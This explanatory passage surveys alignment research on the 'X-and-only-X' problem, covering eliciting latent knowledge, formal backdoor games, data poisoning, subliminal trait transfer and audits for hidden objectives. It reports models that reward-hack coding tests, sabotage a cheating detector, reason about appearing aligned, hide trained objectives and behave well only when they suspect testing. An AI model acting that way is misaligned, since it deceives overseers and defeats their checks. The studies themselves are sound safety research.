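In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and returned to the question of how to find out what a model knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which he wrote that year with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model might represent the theft, but people watching the screen would see nothing wrong. Developers could train a "reporter" to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where people know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that tells what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that tells what a human viewer would believe, so training for X again fails to separate the wanted reporter from the unwanted one.

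*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes a related problem as a game. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger but normally on almost all other inputs. In the game, an attacker first chooses a function f that outputs 0 or 1. A trigger is then picked at random, and the attacker chooses a second function, f*, that disagrees with f on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must tell which, with access to the function's full description.

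With unlimited computing time, the defender can win reliably if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the set of functions the attacker may choose from, a measure of how rich that set is. To win, the defender trains many fresh models, each on a new sample of the suspect function's answers, and rejects the function if most of them disagree with it on the given input. Suppose ε is one in a million and d is 1,000. A sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any on which f and f* differ, so most of the fresh models learn the original behaviour. With enough fresh models, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

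Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who can use any circuit of reasonable size can change the circuit's answer on a single input and scramble the code so that no defender with realistic computing time does noticeably better than a coin toss. Inspecting the code works very well for simpler classes of functions, such as decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long series. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can just count the tests the tree used.

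ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies these results to an AI that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, and acknowledges that the positive results transfer poorly. Such an AI would reason carefully about when to misbehave, whereas the game's trigger is random. Fresh models might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. The negative result depends on a construction that ordinary training is unlikely to produce, but people already find most trained networks nearly unreadable. The game also leaves out Yudkowsky's example of a cube solver that always transmits and always gives the right moves. No trigger changes its output, so it does not count as a backdoor.

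*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the attacker loses this advantage if the trigger can enter a model only through the labels on its training data. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples has, in effect, learned the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover it. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. But to find a hidden Y this way, the defender needs examples of the trigger that someone has already identified.

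ARC's preferred way around scrambled code is to watch the model during training, before its structure becomes unreadable. One of its researchers, writing for ARC in a personal capacity, describes a plan to record structure as training adds it to the weights, use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. Developers could do this without first seeing a catastrophic example. So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of network over random inputs more efficiently than running the network on samples. Its work on detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold, and nobody has turned that idea into a precise conjecture. The researcher adds that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of the structure it hopes to record, and that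 continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

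## Later uses of the phrase, and experiments that bear on the dispute

The phrase "X-and-only-X" did not spread widely. Yudkowsky wrote in 2018 that he had not yet written the problem up, and he appears never to have published a fuller account. Several readers used the phrase in the comments under *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*.

Elsewhere, people mostly discussed the same worry without using the phrase. Rohin Shah, summarizing the critique in his newsletter, said only that an imperfect imitation brings back the problems of reinforcement learning. Zhu (2018), in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, asked whether rewarding an AI for its operator's approval would only teach it to look helpful while it worked on hijacking its reward signal. Here X is looking helpful and Y is the hijacking, though Zhu doesn't use those letters.

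The only substantial later treatment seems to be the LessWrong post *Optimization, speculations on the X and only X problem*, which tries to define "only X", as Yudkowsky did not. The post recommends Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) as background reading, so it dates from late March 2021 at the earliest.

### A definition of "only X"

Before anyone can say that a system optimizes for X alone, they need a way to tell whether a system is optimizing at all. The post compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. The first is that the system is just some computer program, with shorter programs more likely in advance. The second is that it is an ideal agent pursuing some goal, with simpler goals more likely in advance. The ideal agent is modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and takes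 the action with the highest expected reward. The system counts as an optimizer to the extent that the second explanation beats the first:

odds = P(behaviour | ideal agent with some goal) / P(behaviour | some program)

These odds cannot grow without limit, because an ideal agent is itself a program. Suppose the agent takes 500 bits to write down and its goal another 200, and that each bit halves the prior probability. The second explanation takes the agent as given and has to specify only the goal, so its probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰. The first can always describe the same behaviour in 700 bits, by writing out both the agent and the goal, so its probability is at least 2⁻⁷⁰⁰. The odds in favour of "optimizer" are therefore at most 2⁵⁰⁰.

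The post prefers this measure to a simpler one, the average reward a program would receive across all possible environments. Consider a program that prints zeros forever unless its input begins with a particular long random string, in which case it behaves like AIXI. Its average reward is about the same as that of a program that only prints zeros, because the string almost never turns up. The odds measure still classifies the first program as an optimizer, because describing what it does on every input requires describing AIXI. That is the right classification for anyone worried about a hidden Y, but to reach it they need to know what the program does on the one input they are very unlikely to try.

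The post adds a gate to get from "optimizer" to "only X". An arbitrary program proposes an action, and the gate computes how good that action is for X. If the action is among the m best possible actions for X, the system takes it; otherwise, the program has to propose another. A system is an X-and-only-X optimizer if "some arbitrary program behind the gate" explains its behaviour better than "an optimizer for some Y behind the gate". Once the gate has accounted for all the optimization towards X, the remaining behaviour shouldn't look like optimization.

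In the post's example, m is 1,000,000 and two systems do almost equally well at X. The first looks through the million best actions for X and picks the one containing the most zeros. It qualifies, because a very simple program behind the gate could produce the same choices by running through all possible strings, starting with those full of zeros. The second picks whichever of the million actions would lead to the most paperclips. It does not qualify, because the simplest explanation of its choices is that something behind the gate is optimizing for paperclips.

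A gate this wide leaves a lot of room to optimize for Y. *Optimization*, a LessWrong reference page that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, measures optimization in bits, as the base-two logarithm of the number of random tries needed to do as well. A free choice among a million actions therefore allows log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits of optimization for Y. If actions are 1,000-bit strings, the gate uses about 980 bits of selection on X and leaves 20 for everything else. Those 20 bits are available again at every step, so a system that acts 100 times has about 2,000. Lowering m to 1,000 only halves the number of bits available at each step.

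Even with m lowered to 1, the freedom can remain, because many actions can be equally good for X. The silent cube solver and the transmitting one had the same loss, so a gate that uses only the loss cannot choose between them. Something else has to break the tie, and it could be optimizing for Y.

### Safe and unsafe proofs

The post's author gave a clearer example in the comments. Let X be a valid formal proof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. A proof checker would accept any valid proof, but some might not be safe to read. The first in alphabetical order should be safe, and so should one drawn at random from all those shorter than a terabyte. But another could contain the code of a paperclip maximizer, arranged to exploit a flaw in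 the computer that checks it or in the people who read it.

The example suggests a remedy: leave the AI no choice about which proof to hand over. Developers could ask for the first proof in alphabetical order, or for a random one. Either request would specify "X and nothing else chosen", but neither is easy to enforce. A checker can quickly confirm that a proof is valid, but to confirm that it is the first one, it would have to rule out every earlier string. Randomness is no easier to confirm from the output, as the one-way function example showed in the discussion of informed oversight.

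The author called the post speculative and "rambling", and pointed out a gap in the definition. The ideal agents in the second explanation have goals that are functions of what they observe. That description doesn't fit an AI that cares about real objects in a world where its senses can be fooled, such as one that wants to maximize the number of paperclips in existence. The author thought that better formal accounts of such agents, and of agents with limited computing power, could simply be inserted into the definition. The verdict on the paperclip system also depends on how much weight the chosen set of goals gives to paperclips. Developers could not use the definition as a loss function, because the odds involve a sum over all programs and nobody can compute them exactly.

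### What happens when someone changes the system

A commenter called "X and only X" a promising concept, but wanted the definition to consider how a system would behave after a modification, not just in different environments. For example, a very capable general intelligence might have a slot for its goal, with X in the slot. By the post's definition, this system can count as optimizing only for X, yet changing the slot's contents would turn it into an equally capable optimizer for something else.

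The author had not been considering similarity between programs and doubted that it had a clear meaning. Changing one word in the program "if true, do X, otherwise do Y" makes it do Y instead of X, and a layer of encryption can make two nearly identical programs look unrelated. The commenter proposed measuring the distance between programs by how much learning it takes to get from one to the other. The worry is then that a training process that has produced a capable optimizer for X may have done most of the learning needed to produce an optimizer for Y.

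The author replied that in the simplest case learning changes a program's variables but not its code. This distinction does not help much with neural networks, because the code that runs the network stays the same throughout training and nearly everything of interest is in the weights. Developers also keep adjusting those weights after they have a model they like, so it matters in practice how much a small amount of further training can change a model. Researchers have since produced some evidence on this.

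### Does training for X bring in Y?

The experiments below test assumptions on which Yudkowsky and Christiano differed, although none of them uses Yudkowsky's phrase or was designed to settle the dispute.

The most direct evidence about imitation comes from *Subliminal Learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues published in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model some trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

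They then repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made malicious, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave malicious answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of harmless teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or from very closely related ones. To see why, suppose both start from the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the outputs on the training questions respond to small changes in the weights. One small step of training the student to match the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by an amount proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative. So the student moves towards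 the teacher's trait, or at least not away from it, whatever the questions are about. If the student starts from different weights, its training step has no particular relation to Δ.

This result counts against relying on a close match between answers. In Christiano's loop, each new model learns from a group that includes copies of the previous model. If both models were trained from the same base, a fault in the old one could pass to the new one through answers that every reviewer would consider harmless. But the student acquired what the teacher already had, as Yudkowsky expected of an exact copy, so the experiment does not show that imitation creates a Y where there was none. A human demonstrator shares no starting weights with the model, so a person's hidden faults should not spread this way. Developers who suspect a fault in the old model could also train the new one from a different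 base, though this would take extra resources.

Yudkowsky originally had reinforcement learning in mind, and MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, also from 2025. They used coding tasks from the company's real training runs, choosing ones that a model could cheat on, for instance by ending the test program early in a way that the grader recorded as a pass. They first taught the model about such tricks, through additional documents or its instructions, and then trained it with ordinary rewards for passing the tests.

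The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also became worse on every measure of misalignment they used, although none of the rewards concerned those behaviours. When they asked it to work on the code for their own research project, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned in half of its answers. After standard safety training on chat-style questions, it behaved well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

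Here X is "the grader records a pass" and Y includes the sabotage, so the study looks like good evidence for Yudkowsky, but the result of one remedy also fits Christiano's view. When the instructions during training told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. The models trained with and without this instruction exploited the same reward equally thoroughly, so a developer looking only at the score could not have told them apart, which is Yudkowsky's point. But a one-line change to the instructions removed most of the problem, which fits Christiano's view that misalignment has specific causes that people can find and remove.

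The researchers chose tasks that were open to cheating and made sure the model knew how to cheat, so the study can't show how often this would happen by itself. Ordinary tests also found the resulting Y, while Yudkowsky was most concerned about cases in which they would not.

### Can an overseer find Y?

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran an early trial of Christiano's worst-case techniques in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They had a language model continue stories and built a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. People then searched for injuries that the classifier missed, some of them using a software tool, and the classifier was trained on what they found. This training tripled the time an unaided person needed to find another failure and doubled the time with the tool, from 13 to 26 minutes. The classifier still performed as well on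 ordinary text, and it could be very strict without making the stories noticeably worse.

Adversarial training helped and had little downside, as Christiano had hoped, but a person with the right tool could still beat the classifier in under half an hour. If each further round of training doubled the time again, an attacker would need roughly two years after about 15 more rounds. Ziegler and colleagues did not show that the doubling would continue, and they measured resistance to the kinds of attack they had trained against. Their classifier also had no aims of its own, so the study did not test the method on a model that is trying to avoid detection.

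Zhu described a way to deter such a model. The overseer picks some of the agent's actions at random, questions the agent about its reasons in great detail, and punishes it severely for any sign of subversion. Zhu compared this to a tax audit. If an audit happens 1% of the time and always succeeds, the penalty has to be more than 99 times what the agent gains by getting away with it. If audits succeed only half the time, the penalty has to be more than 199 times the gain. If audits never uncover the hidden reasoning, no penalty is large enough. Zhu admitted that nothing guarantees the agent's explanations will match its thinking, but expected honesty to be the easiest way for it to earn its reward.

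The result then depends on how good the auditors are. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a blind game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things they supposedly score highly by mistake, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model learned about these supposed errors from invented research documents, and it went on to exploit ones it had read about but never practised exploiting. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

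Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often label. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, failed. These results fit both men's arguments. Yudkowsky thought that reading outputs would not be enough, and Christiano planned to give the overseer much more than outputs. The results support Christiano more, since the teams with more access succeeded. But those teams knew that there was something to find, the model was no cleverer than they were, and the training data contained the documents that gave it the objective, which would not exist for an aim that arose by itself during training.

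*AuditBench*, a 2026 successor, suggests that this last point matters. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked. They then had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confessing made models even harder to catch. This shows that success at finding one planted Y is a poor predictor of success at finding the next. The models hid things because researchers had trained them to, so the results don't settle whether Zhu was wrong to expect honesty by default.

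Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. A good result from such a model is evidence only of how it acts when it thinks someone may be checking.
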